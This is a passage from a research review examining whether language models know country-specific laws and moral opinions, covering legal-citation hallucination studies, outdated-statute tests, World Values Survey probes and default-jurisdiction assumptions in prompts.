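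Such surveys are difficult for hidden acts. KFN's *Central findings of the evaluation* (2025) reports a Lower Saxony criminological research institute's official evaluation of Germany's Prostitute Protection Act. The researchers reached an unusually wide range of people in the trade, but they could not establish how representative their sample was, because nobody has reliable figures on how many people sell sex in Germany. A survey like this can still show the risk of a penalty among participants, but that risk may not hold for people who avoid researchers, who probably avoid registration too. Cannabis use would be easier to start with, since population surveys already cover it.

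### What models state when asked

In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues tested whether models know the law equally well in different places. They took 100 legal problems from posts on a Reddit advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. After removing wording that gave away the country, they presented each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer the question, cite a provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and checked the summaries.

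An answer counted as a hallucination if the summary did not accurately describe the law at the place cited. The lawyers called a hallucination minor if the summary got most of the essentials right, and major otherwise.

| Share of answers | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Major hallucination, crime and traffic only | 11% | 37% | 52% |

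The differences between cities are substantial and are largest for crime and traffic, the category closest to the acts in simulation studies. However, the models knew more than these percentages indicate. In one answer about Los Angeles, a model correctly said that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, and the lawyers marked this as a minor hallucination. A major hallucination could also involve a real rule with the wrong citation. Only 0.5% of answers cited a law that did not exist.

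Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them. Some of their results support this. All 32 answers that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, were wrong, compared with 39% of the 33 that cited Australia's national employment act. The organisation of the law may also matter, because it is easier to cite the right law when there are fewer to choose from. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the answers for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, compared with 78 for London.

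Prompting in the local language made little difference in a comparison of two data-protection laws. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested whether three freely available models could name the article that governed a given matter under either the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, with each question in both Arabic and English. On direct questions, the models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Over both laws together, two of the models did slightly better in English and the third did slightly better in Arabic.

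Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, including 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures for individual models are rough. The gap between the two laws is still much too large to be due to sampling chance. For research on country priors, this result suggests that writing a prompt in Arabic will not supply Saudi law that a model never learned, although it could well change other things the model associates with the scene.

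Some questions had no correct article to cite, for example because they concerned a right to data portability, which the Saudi law does not contain. The models recognised this in 89% of such answers about the GDPR but only 50% about the Saudi law, and most of the remaining Saudi answers cited an article anyway. The models rated their confidence at 0.8 or higher in 91% of all fabricated citations, so their stated confidence is a poor test of whether they know a law. Repeating the question is a better test. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and found that answers repeated word for word were much less likely to be hallucinations.

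Asking a model for the number of a legal article is a harder test than a country prior requires, because the model only needs to know the legal outcome. A Saudi shopkeeper may know that he needs a customer's consent without knowing which article requires it, and a model could simulate him well with the same knowledge.

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests outcomes more directly, by holding the facts fixed and changing the jurisdiction. It uses 385 sets of facts with no sign of a country in them, and legal professionals checked the result under the law of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and, in Germany, on a parent's consent before or after the purchase. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it.

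The benchmark has three tasks. In the single task, a model chooses the outcome for one named jurisdiction. In the joint task, it chooses among options that each give an outcome for all three jurisdictions. In the matching task, it matches each jurisdiction to the right outcome from a pool.

| Fully correct answers | Single | Joint | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |
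| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |

Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models from the simulated-crime study, scored 96.1%, which suggests that it can often identify a legal outcome when the question names the jurisdiction and offers a few options. But the high scores are partly a result of how the researchers built the test. Before the lawyers saw a question, three other models had to agree on the answer and cite matching legal authorities. Questions on obscure points of law, where models tend to disagree, would often have failed this filter. The benchmark also leaves out India, so it doesn't show what Llama had learned about country D.

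Yang and colleagues attribute the low matching scores to models having learned the possible outcomes but assigning them to the wrong legal systems. That explanation is plausible for Llama, which matched California correctly 78% of the time, Germany 66% and China 42%. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6, which scored between 47% and 51% on each jurisdiction and got all three right 44% of the time. If those percentages cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 must have missed all three jurisdictions in at least 42% of them, whereas a model that confused two jurisdictions would often still get the third right. It also scored 98% on the joint task, where the wrong options included outcomes swapped between jurisdictions, which suggests it had learned which outcome belongs to which. The answer format may explain more of its failures than confusion about the law does.

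These results are hard to reduce to one figure for how much law a model knows, because the same model may choose the right outcome from a list but fail to cite the provision behind it and mishandle a matching exercise on the same facts. A study of the country prior should rely mainly on plain questions about outcomes, since those are closest to what an ordinary person might know.

### When the law has changed

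A model's information about a rule can also be out of date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, studied this with German statutes. They used a language model to write questions whose answers changed when a provision changed, and legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 it produced. Of the accepted questions, 115 depended on amendments after 1 November 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the two models they tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

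In one question, a tenant emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of his lease. The email is valid because the law has required only a legible text since January 2025; before that, it required a signed document. Without help, ChatGPT reached the right outcome in 40% of the questions but applied the right version of the law in only 14%. Claude reached the right outcome in 24% and applied the right version in only 5%. When a retrieval system supplied the text in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome in 83% to 87% of cases.

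The unaided scores are well below the roughly 50% that random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give, but they don't show that the models knew no German law. The experts kept only questions where the old and new versions of the law led to different outcomes, so a model that applied the old law perfectly would fail. Claude also declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, as instructed when it had too little information. Excluding those raises its score to about 30%.

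The same applies to simulated behaviour. If a country legalised an act last year and the model's simulated people still avoid it, they may be following the old law. If so, a researcher who compared their behaviour only with the current statute would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about the law. A reform can therefore also serve as an experiment, if the researcher knows when each model's training data end.

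Missing data cannot explain every error about dates. Prior and colleagues also asked newer models about events that happened before an amendment, when the older version of the law applied. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before an amendment allowed this. On the 113 questions that depended on a single provision, the models reached the right outcome unaided only 35% to 50% of the time. Many of the old rules had been in force for years, and the models had presumably seen text about them.

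Language models have trouble naming the version of a law in force on a given date, even when they have no case to decide. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash had the best result on this task for Chinese statutes, about 61%. It scored 93% when it only had to say whether a particular version was in force. Some of the gap comes from the form of the answer, since models often gave the right statute but left out the label that identifies the version.

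The clearest evidence that models can know a law and fail to apply it comes from Chinese civil cases. In 2021 China replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code, but the older statutes still govern many disputes over earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024. It gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court cited. A provision counted as correct only if the model also chose the right version.

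All nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when an older statute did. In most of their errors, they cited the Code instead of the older law. Yet when the researchers showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when new law applies to old events.

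One objection is that recognising an old provision is easier than recalling it, so the models might not have known the old statutes well enough to cite them. Huang and colleagues partly answer this with another condition, in which they added a hint to consider when events happened and whether a law applied retroactively. The hint did not name a provision or give a rule for choosing the version. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases rose from 24% to 42%. Since the hint contained none of the old statutes, the model must already have been able to produce the additional correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort improved less, from 1% to 11%, and a lack of recall may still explain part of its failure.

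### What a match between knowledge and behaviour would mean

Suppose a model's simulated people sell sex more readily in a country that permits it, but the model cannot identify that country's law when asked directly. The match is then unlikely to come from knowledge of the written law. It more likely comes from what the model associates with how people there behave, what they think, or the country's reputation.

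A model may know a rule and still fail a quiz about it. It may refuse to discuss prostitution, misread the word "legal", use the wrong answer format, or know what the rule says but get its section number wrong. The researcher should therefore ask about the same fact in several ways before concluding that the model does not know it.

A model that correctly answers a question about the law may still not apply that law in a simulation. The models that Huang and colleagues tested were explicitly asked to find the applicable law, and they still often failed to use rules that they could recognise. A model asked only to predict whether a man accepts some cash is probably even less likely to use what it knows about statutes. The quiz and the simulation should also take place in separate conversations because, as the effect of the hint suggests, a question about the law could change the choices that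 follow.

A convincing case for country D would therefore need two results from the same model. If D is India, the model should first be able to describe Indian law as punishing soliciting in public but not a private sale of sex between adults. Second, the Indians it simulates should be more willing to accept a private offer than to solicit on the street, and this difference should be larger than in a country that treats both acts alike. A general association between India and prostitution would make both choices more common, and people everywhere may find soliciting more embarrassing, so only the extra difference in India would point to the law.

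## What people tolerate, and whether models know it

A model may have learned a country's opinions and not its law. This is easier to check in one respect, because researchers can compare the model's answers with large existing surveys of people's views on prostitution, divorce and theft in dozens of countries.

### How surveys measure tolerance

The World Values Survey (WVS) interviews people around the world in repeated waves. In its seventh wave, which began in 2017, respondents rated 19 behaviours from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The list includes prostitution, homosexuality, divorce, cheating on taxes, stealing property and a man beating his wife. Researchers average the ratings within each country and often rescale them to run from −1 to +1. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked people in about 40 countries whether each of eight behaviours was morally acceptable,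 morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

Countries disagree much more about sex and family than about theft and violence. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much WVS country averages vary. Converted back to the 10-point scale, the standard deviation is about two points for homosexuality and for sex before marriage, but about half a point for stealing and for violence against other people.

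Neither survey asks about the law, and a respondent can think prostitution is wrong without wanting the police to punish it. The WVS item gives one rating for "prostitution", without separating the seller, the buyer and the brothel owner. A rating is also an opinion given to an interviewer, which may not match what the respondent does or tolerates from a neighbour.

Missing answers can also distort a country's score. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report that gaps in the WVS concentrate on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging. The scale starts at 1, "never justifiable", so a refusal to answer counts as an even harsher judgment. If a fifth of respondents refused and the rest averaged 4, the country's score would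 fall to 3.2.

Scoring the Pew answers involves a similar choice. Researchers usually count "acceptable" as +1, "unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0. A country where half the people call contraception acceptable and half say it is not a moral issue scores 0.5. So does a country where three-quarters call it acceptable and a quarter call it unacceptable, though the first country is surely more tolerant.

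### When opinion and law disagree

Adultery shows how far opinion and law can diverge. In Pew's 2026 survey, 92% of respondents in Turkey and in Indonesia condemned affairs, compared with 53% in France. Yet adultery has not been a crime in Turkey since the 1990s, and it is not a crime in France. Indonesia's criminal code punishes it if the spouse or another close relative complains.

If a model had absorbed the law, the spouses it simulates in Turkey and France should be about equally willing to have an affair, and those in Indonesia less willing. If it had absorbed public opinion, those in Turkey should resemble those in Indonesia instead. Comparing these three countries can't establish which the model absorbed, because they also differ in religion, wealth and much else. But even this limited comparison isn't possible with theft and assault, which are crimes everywhere.

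### How researchers probe a model for moral opinion

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, developed a probe that later studies adapted. It starts with an unfinished sentence that names a country and an act, such as "In Turkey getting a divorce is". The researcher adds two opposite endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and reads from the model how probable each one is. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over five pairs of endings:

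score = average of [log P(approving ending) − log P(condemning ending)]

Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 1% and "wrong" 2% after the sentence about Turkey (all figures here are invented). The score for this pair is log(0.01/0.02), or −0.69. If the probabilities are 3% and 1% after the same sentence about France, the score is 1.10, so the model leans toward approval in France and disapproval in Turkey. Most of the probability goes to other words, such as "difficult" or "legal", which the score doesn't include.

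Ramezani and Xu's formula uses only the probability of the last word, but in one of the five pairs, "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", both phrases end in the same word. For this pair, the formula therefore measures how likely "justifiable" is to follow "always" or "never", not which phrase the model is more likely to produce.

The researcher then repeats the procedure for every country and act and calculates the correlation between the model's scores and the survey scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most of the studies calculate a single correlation across all acts and countries, which can make a model look much better informed about countries than it is.

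| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce, survey | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Divorce, model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stealing, survey | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Stealing, model | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The correlation across the six combinations is 0.89, even though the model has no information about how the countries differ. Its answers only have to reflect that people everywhere object more to theft than to divorce.

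An experiment by Ramezani and Xu suggests that this happens with real models. They trained GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on survey answers from most of the WVS countries and then tested it on 11 countries left out of training. Its correlation with the survey answers from those 11 rose from 0.23 to 0.76. Some of the gain may come from similarities between neighbouring countries, but much of it probably comes from general information about which acts people condemn.

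### Results from GPT-3 to the models of 2025

Without any training on the surveys, the largest GPT-2 model that Ramezani and Xu tested had a correlation of 0.21 with the WVS. GPT-3, its much larger successor, reached 0.41. On the Pew survey, GPT-2 reached 0.47 and GPT-3 reached 0.50, which rose to 0.66 when GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions. Both models did better for rich Western countries than for the rest of the world. Relative to the survey, GPT-3 overstated how acceptable people in non-Western and poorer countries find wife-beating, political violence and six other acts. For rich Western countries, it understated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

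GPT-3 could also reproduce sentences from the Pew survey's website, so the site was evidently in its training data. But its scores and its ranking of countries differed from Pew's, so it had not simply memorised the results. A model that had memorised a published table would do well on these tests, but the table would not help it with acts that no survey covers.

Mohammadi and co-authors ran two larger comparisons. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, June 2025) used the probe for open models and asked OpenAI's models for a direct rating from −1 to +1. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, October 2025) reported both kinds of score for 20 models, and had each model recall the country's norms and reason about them before giving a direct rating. The table gives the correlations with the WVS for four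 models that appear in both studies.

| | Probe, June | Probe, October | Direct rating, June | Direct rating, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.66 | – | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The best result in October was 0.90, for Claude 3 Opus. The step-by-step reasoning may explain why direct ratings improved between the studies, but it cannot explain why the probe score for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models in the simulated-crime study, rose from 0.04 to 0.66. For the October probe, the researchers replaced two of the five pairs of endings and handled missing survey answers differently, but both changes seem too small to explain the rise. They also rescaled the scores differently, but that does not change a correlation. In June the researchers wrote that OpenAI's interface did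 not provide the probabilities that the probe needs, yet the October results include a probe score for every model. Llama's probe score changed too much between the studies to show what the model has learned, and survey-style tests more generally have this problem.

The October study also reports the average error for each act, which is more informative than the pooled correlation. On a scale from −1 to +1, the three best models were off by an average of 0.22 for stealing. Countries differ so little on stealing that using the world average for every country would have given an average error of no more than about 0.12. Countries differ far more on homosexuality, where the models' average error was 0.31 and using the world average could have given an error as large as 0.46. Some of the models' error for stealing may come from rating it too high or too low everywhere, which would leave the order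 of countries intact. Still, their ratings for stealing are no evidence that they have learned how opinion on it varies between countries.

Averaged over all 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models have had less data about non-Western countries. Part of the gap could also arise because a high correlation is easier to achieve where people judge different acts very differently. If a country accepts divorce and condemns theft, a model can raise its correlation by rating the two differently, which it can do less easily where both are condemned.

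### One scale for eighteen acts

Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, avoided the pooling problem by standardising scores within each act. General differences between acts, such as people minding theft more than divorce, therefore could not raise the correlation. In October 2023 they asked GPT-4 to estimate the average rating of 18 acts in 63 countries, and the overall correlation was 0.47. Mohammadi and colleagues later reported 0.85 for GPT-4 with the acts pooled. The prompt and the selection of countries also differed, but pooling probably accounts for much of the gap.

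GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by act, with a correlation of 0.90 for homosexuality and 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport. Strimling and colleagues divided the acts into personal or sexual ones, including prostitution, abortion and divorce, and violent or dishonest ones, including theft, bribery and wife-beating. They also divided the countries into those above and below a national income of $4,255 per person.

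| | Higher-income countries | Lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or sexual acts | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Violent or dishonest acts | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The type of act affected GPT-4's accuracy more than a country's income did. GPT-4 was more accurate about sex and family in poor countries than about violence and dishonesty in rich ones.

To find out why, Strimling and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many related ratings. Two scales, one for each type of act, together explained 78% of the variation in the survey answers. The two were almost unrelated, so a country's acceptance of divorce is a poor guide to its acceptance of bribery. A single scale explained 78% of the variation in GPT-4's estimates. In those estimates, countries tolerant of divorce and homosexuality tended to be intolerant of violence and dishonesty. The average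 estimates for the two types of act had a correlation of −0.86, compared with 0.14 in the survey.

The single scale looks like a ranking of countries from conservative to liberal. When Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how liberal each country is, from 0 to 100, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with real opinion on the personal and sexual acts. GPT-4's separate estimates for the eight acts, averaged for each country, reached 0.85, so asking about each act added almost nothing to a general impression of the country.

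A little algebra shows why a general impression goes so far. Let λ be the correlation between opinion on one act and the survey's underlying scale, and let ρ be the correlation between that scale and the model's ranking of countries. If whatever is peculiar to the act is unrelated to the ranking, the model's correlation for the act is

r = λ × ρ

In the survey, λ is 0.94 for prostitution. A model whose ranking had a ρ of 0.85 would therefore score about 0.80 on prostitution without knowing any country's attitudes to it. It would do about equally well on casual sex and abortion. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that two dimensions explain 71% of the variation in values between societies, so a model can do well on many survey questions with very little information.

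GPT-4's scale is a stereotype by the definition used here, because it applies one generalisation about a country to many different acts. It happens to be accurate for sex and family, but not for violence and dishonesty, where GPT-4 barely distinguished Armenia from the Philippines, the two countries furthest apart in the survey.

The survey itself may partly explain the poor results on violence and dishonesty. Nearly everyone condemns stealing, so a country's average depends on the few respondents who choose a higher number. People in some cultures may also avoid the ends of a scale regardless of the question. If the differences between countries partly reflect how people use the scale, no model could predict them from knowledge of morals alone. But this would not justify GPT-4's confident assumption that conservative countries are more tolerant of violence, which the survey does not support.

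The same assumption might explain why Llama's assault rates in the simulated-crime study were so much higher in the two developing countries, if the model treats poorer countries as more conservative and conservative countries as more violent. It would not explain the high rates of prostitution in country D. If D is India, a liberal-to-conservative ranking should have put its prostitution rate well below those of the developed countries, but D came first for Qwen and a close second for Llama. Poverty or lenient law would fit that result better.

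### Newer models and everyday norms

More recent models still do well when a test reduces a country to a couple of broad dimensions. Daryani and colleagues had four models from 2026 answer ten WVS questions for 40 countries, then placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. On average, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their real positions, while a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. *The Culture Within* (2026) found for 43 countries that similar values in the survey also tend to go with similar representations inside a model.

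However, the survey wave that best matched a model's answers was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and naming the year in the prompt did not help. After a legal reform, simulated people may therefore reflect outdated opinion as well as the old law.

Models do much worse on specific norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating for each society. Within each scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. The models also estimated the differences between societies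 at less than half their real size.

Models do much better in tests within one country. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked models to predict how Americans would rate 555 scenarios of the same kind. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants did, and GPT-5 beat 97.8% of them. So GPT-5 predicts very well which behaviours Americans consider appropriate, but predicts poorly how ratings of the same behaviour differ between societies. A country prior depends on the second ability, which a pooled correlation mixes with the first.

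The 90-society survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict students' ratings instead, the correlation with the students' answers was still only 0.30. Prompting in the local language helped a little. However, no model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, although people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

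The models tracked differences between societies relatively well for kissing and flirting, and generally did better on behaviours that respondents objected to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. That would fit GPT-4's better results on sex and family, and it gives some reason to expect models to predict tolerance of prostitution better than tolerance of fare-dodging. The explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

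Errors were also smaller for more developed societies. But ratings in those societies tended to be closer to the world average and to vary more between scenarios, and both features were associated with smaller errors. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these features, most of the advantage disappeared, and for some models all of it did. The gap between Western and other countries in earlier studies may likewise overstate how much less models know about the rest of the world.

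### Norms that GPT-4o read into film plots

All of these tests ask for a rating, but Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that a model's answers to survey questions may not carry over to realistic situations. They gave GPT-4o plot summaries of 80 films from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked it to list the social norms it found in each story. People with a background in the film's country did the same, and a separate group from that country rated both sets of norms.

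The raters found GPT-4o's norms about as accurate as the human-written ones, though slightly less so for the Chinese films. They also rated GPT-4o's norms as more generic, which makes accuracy easier to achieve because nearly everyone can agree with a bland enough rule. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from the film's country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plot already revealed the country. Its norms were also less stereotypical than the ones people wrote about their own countries.

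The stereotypes reappeared when Liu and colleagues changed the task. They took norms that raters had marked as stereotypical, added a few that contradict a stereotype, and asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with each from 1 to 5 as a person from a given country. Answering as a Chinese person, it mostly disagreed that "it is bad to work all of the time", whereas Chinese raters moderately agreed. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that society discourages young bachelors from living alone, but the Iranian raters were divided. It correctly predicted that Indians would strongly agree that it is commendable to marry within one's religion, although the raters also considered this norm a stereotype.

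These examples were selected, and most people in the study lived in English-speaking countries, so the examples do not show how often GPT-4o exaggerates. In a separate comparison using 20 norms from each country, GPT-4o's ratings with no country named were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person.

The simulated-crime study uses single-letter answers, so it resembles the rating task more than the writing task. A model that writes carefully about Indian or Chinese customs could therefore still rely on a stereotype when choosing for a simulated Indian or Chinese person.

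## What a prompt conveys when it names no country and no law

Researchers who test what a model has learned about a country usually name the country, but people who use chatbots often don't. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 requests for information from real conversations. One was "When was the first child labor law passed?", which has a different answer in each country. A model that replies with a single date has to assume a country's rules, and that country is its default jurisdiction. In the paper's evaluation of three models' responses to real requests, defaulting to a US perspective was among the four most common faults.

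A model's default assumptions make a country prior harder to measure. A researcher might leave out the country to get a neutral version for comparison, but the model may then answer as if the question were about the United States. The language of the prompt, a currency or a character's name can also suggest a country the researcher did not intend.

### How little it takes to suggest a country

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote English conversations with hints about which of ten countries the user came from. A French user might mention buying a thermometer from the retailer Fnac, or give a phone number in the French format. The models almost never identified the country without hints, but they were right about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two.

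The models used this information less than they could have. When the user asked for the temperature or distance shown in a picture, the models often answered in the wrong unit for a country they could identify. The bigger models mostly stopped making this mistake when instructed to work out the user's background before answering. So a model may recognise the hint in a euro price added to a story even if its choices stay the same.

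Miao and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's country with no prior conversation. The most common response was that they could not tell, but when they named a country, it was usually the United States. One of the Qwen models named it 94% of the time. Yet without hints, the models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use in daily life, while Gemini gave every price in dollars. A model's default for one kind of question therefore does not reliably predict its default for another.

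Names can also suggest a country. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt said that someone called Li Wei lived in Russia, but a small Mistral model followed the Chinese associations of the name. One example from a small model doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to choose characters' names carefully in a simulation.

Language is an even stronger hint. In a small test with translated conversations, Miao and colleagues found that the user's country was almost trivial to guess from the language alone. But language is less effective than naming the country at producing local answers. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between an American answer and a local one, for instance when asking which first name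 is common "here". They compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with English questions that began "I live in Turkey" or the equivalent. Models chose the local answer more often when the prompt named the country, by 20 percentage points for a large Llama model and 37 for a small one. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, closed much of the gap.

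### Which country's rules a model supplies

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, directly measured which jurisdictions chatbots assume by default. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four developed by companies in the United States and three by companies in China.

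Each prompt was run with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only the single best answer. A bilingual annotator labelled the 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written each one. An answer counted as American or Chinese if it named that country or relied on its institutions, such as the US tax agency. Answers based on any other single jurisdiction were labelled "other", and those that named two or more without settling on one were "multiple". Answers that gave only general principles were "generic", and refusals and off-topic answers were "none". A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first annotator on 83% of them.

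Wang and Suresh published the results separately for American and Chinese models. Pooled over all seven, they are as follows.

| Instructions | English prompt: US rules | English prompt: no single country | Chinese prompt: Chinese rules | Chinese prompt: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

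Without added instructions, the default is stronger in Chinese than in English, although the last row might suggest otherwise. In English, the models usually compared countries or spoke in general terms until the instruction pushed them to choose. In Chinese, about half of the answers used Chinese rules even without the instruction, and adding it hardly changed that. This matters for simulations that require a single-letter answer, because that format leaves no room to hedge and could bring out a default that a longer answer would not show.

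The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used US rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American ones. Under every set of instructions, every model used US rules more often in English and Chinese rules more often in Chinese.

Wang and Suresh stress that they did not isolate the effect of language. The mix of training data, human feedback during post-training, hidden location settings in a commercial service and the wording of the translations could all contribute. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt also contains a legal cue, the mainland term for administrative reconsideration.

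Guessing a user's country from the language of the prompt can be reasonable. Someone who asks about unemployment insurance in simplified Chinese probably lives in China. But the guess is wrong for a Chinese student in Germany, who may get a fluent answer about the wrong country's system.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions that name no place, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the responses included the American answer. The figure would have been 26% if each response had given the answer for a randomly chosen country where people speak the language.

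However, these figures count every response that includes the American answer, even alongside the local one. Asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one. Instruction tuning increased the share of responses that included the American answer in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, but it also made models list more answers, and the two increases were closely correlated. Part of the increase in the American share may therefore reflect longer lists rather than a stronger assumption that the user is American.

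Among countries that share a language, the models generally favoured those with more speakers. In French, they favoured France over Haiti and Mali, and in Spanish they favoured Spain and Mexico over Honduras and Bolivia. A researcher who writes in French and names no country is therefore likely to get answers about France.

Models showed little American bias on the three questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues classified as law, which covered jaywalking, paid leave and pepper spray. They gave the American answer only 5 percentage points more often than expected, compared with 30 points for questions about the state and country. But the state and country category also includes legal questions, on the drinking age, the minimum age for a driving licence and whether drivers may turn right on a red light. The low figure for the three law questions is therefore not good evidence that models avoid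 defaulting to US law.

### Whether models notice that the law varies

A model could avoid assuming a country by pointing out that the answer depends on where the user lives. Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) tested whether models do this in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, using 100 questions about acts that are legal in some countries and illegal in others, such as "Can I own a gun?" They asked five models in English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and limited the answers to 50 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, after machine translation into English where necessary. An answer scored 5 if it recognised that the law differs between countries, 3 if it acknowledged some differences but focused on one country, and 1 if it treated the law as universal or got it wrong.

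GPT-5 had the highest average, 4.85, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.23, Gemini with 4.03, Llama 4 Scout with 3.74 and Qwen3 with 3.38. An answer below the top grade of 5 loses two to four points, so at least 92% of GPT-5's answers must have scored 5, and at least 40% of Qwen3's must have scored lower. Qwen3 did poorly in Chinese because it answered as if the user were in China and applied only Chinese law. This fits the strong Chinese default that Wang and Suresh found, although Qwen3 also scored poorly in Hindi and Swahili.

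The scores are approximate. When Basu and colleagues had other models grade a sample of answers from the wider study, GPT-5's grades averaged 0.6 higher than Gemini's, and Qwen's averaged 0.5 lower than Gemini's. The choice of judge could change a score by about as much as the gap between GPT-5 and Llama. The ranking is probably more reliable, since all five models had the same judge. The test also doesn't measure legal knowledge, because a model that cannot state any country's gun law can earn full marks by answering "it depends on your country".

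### Testing whether a language carries a country's institutions

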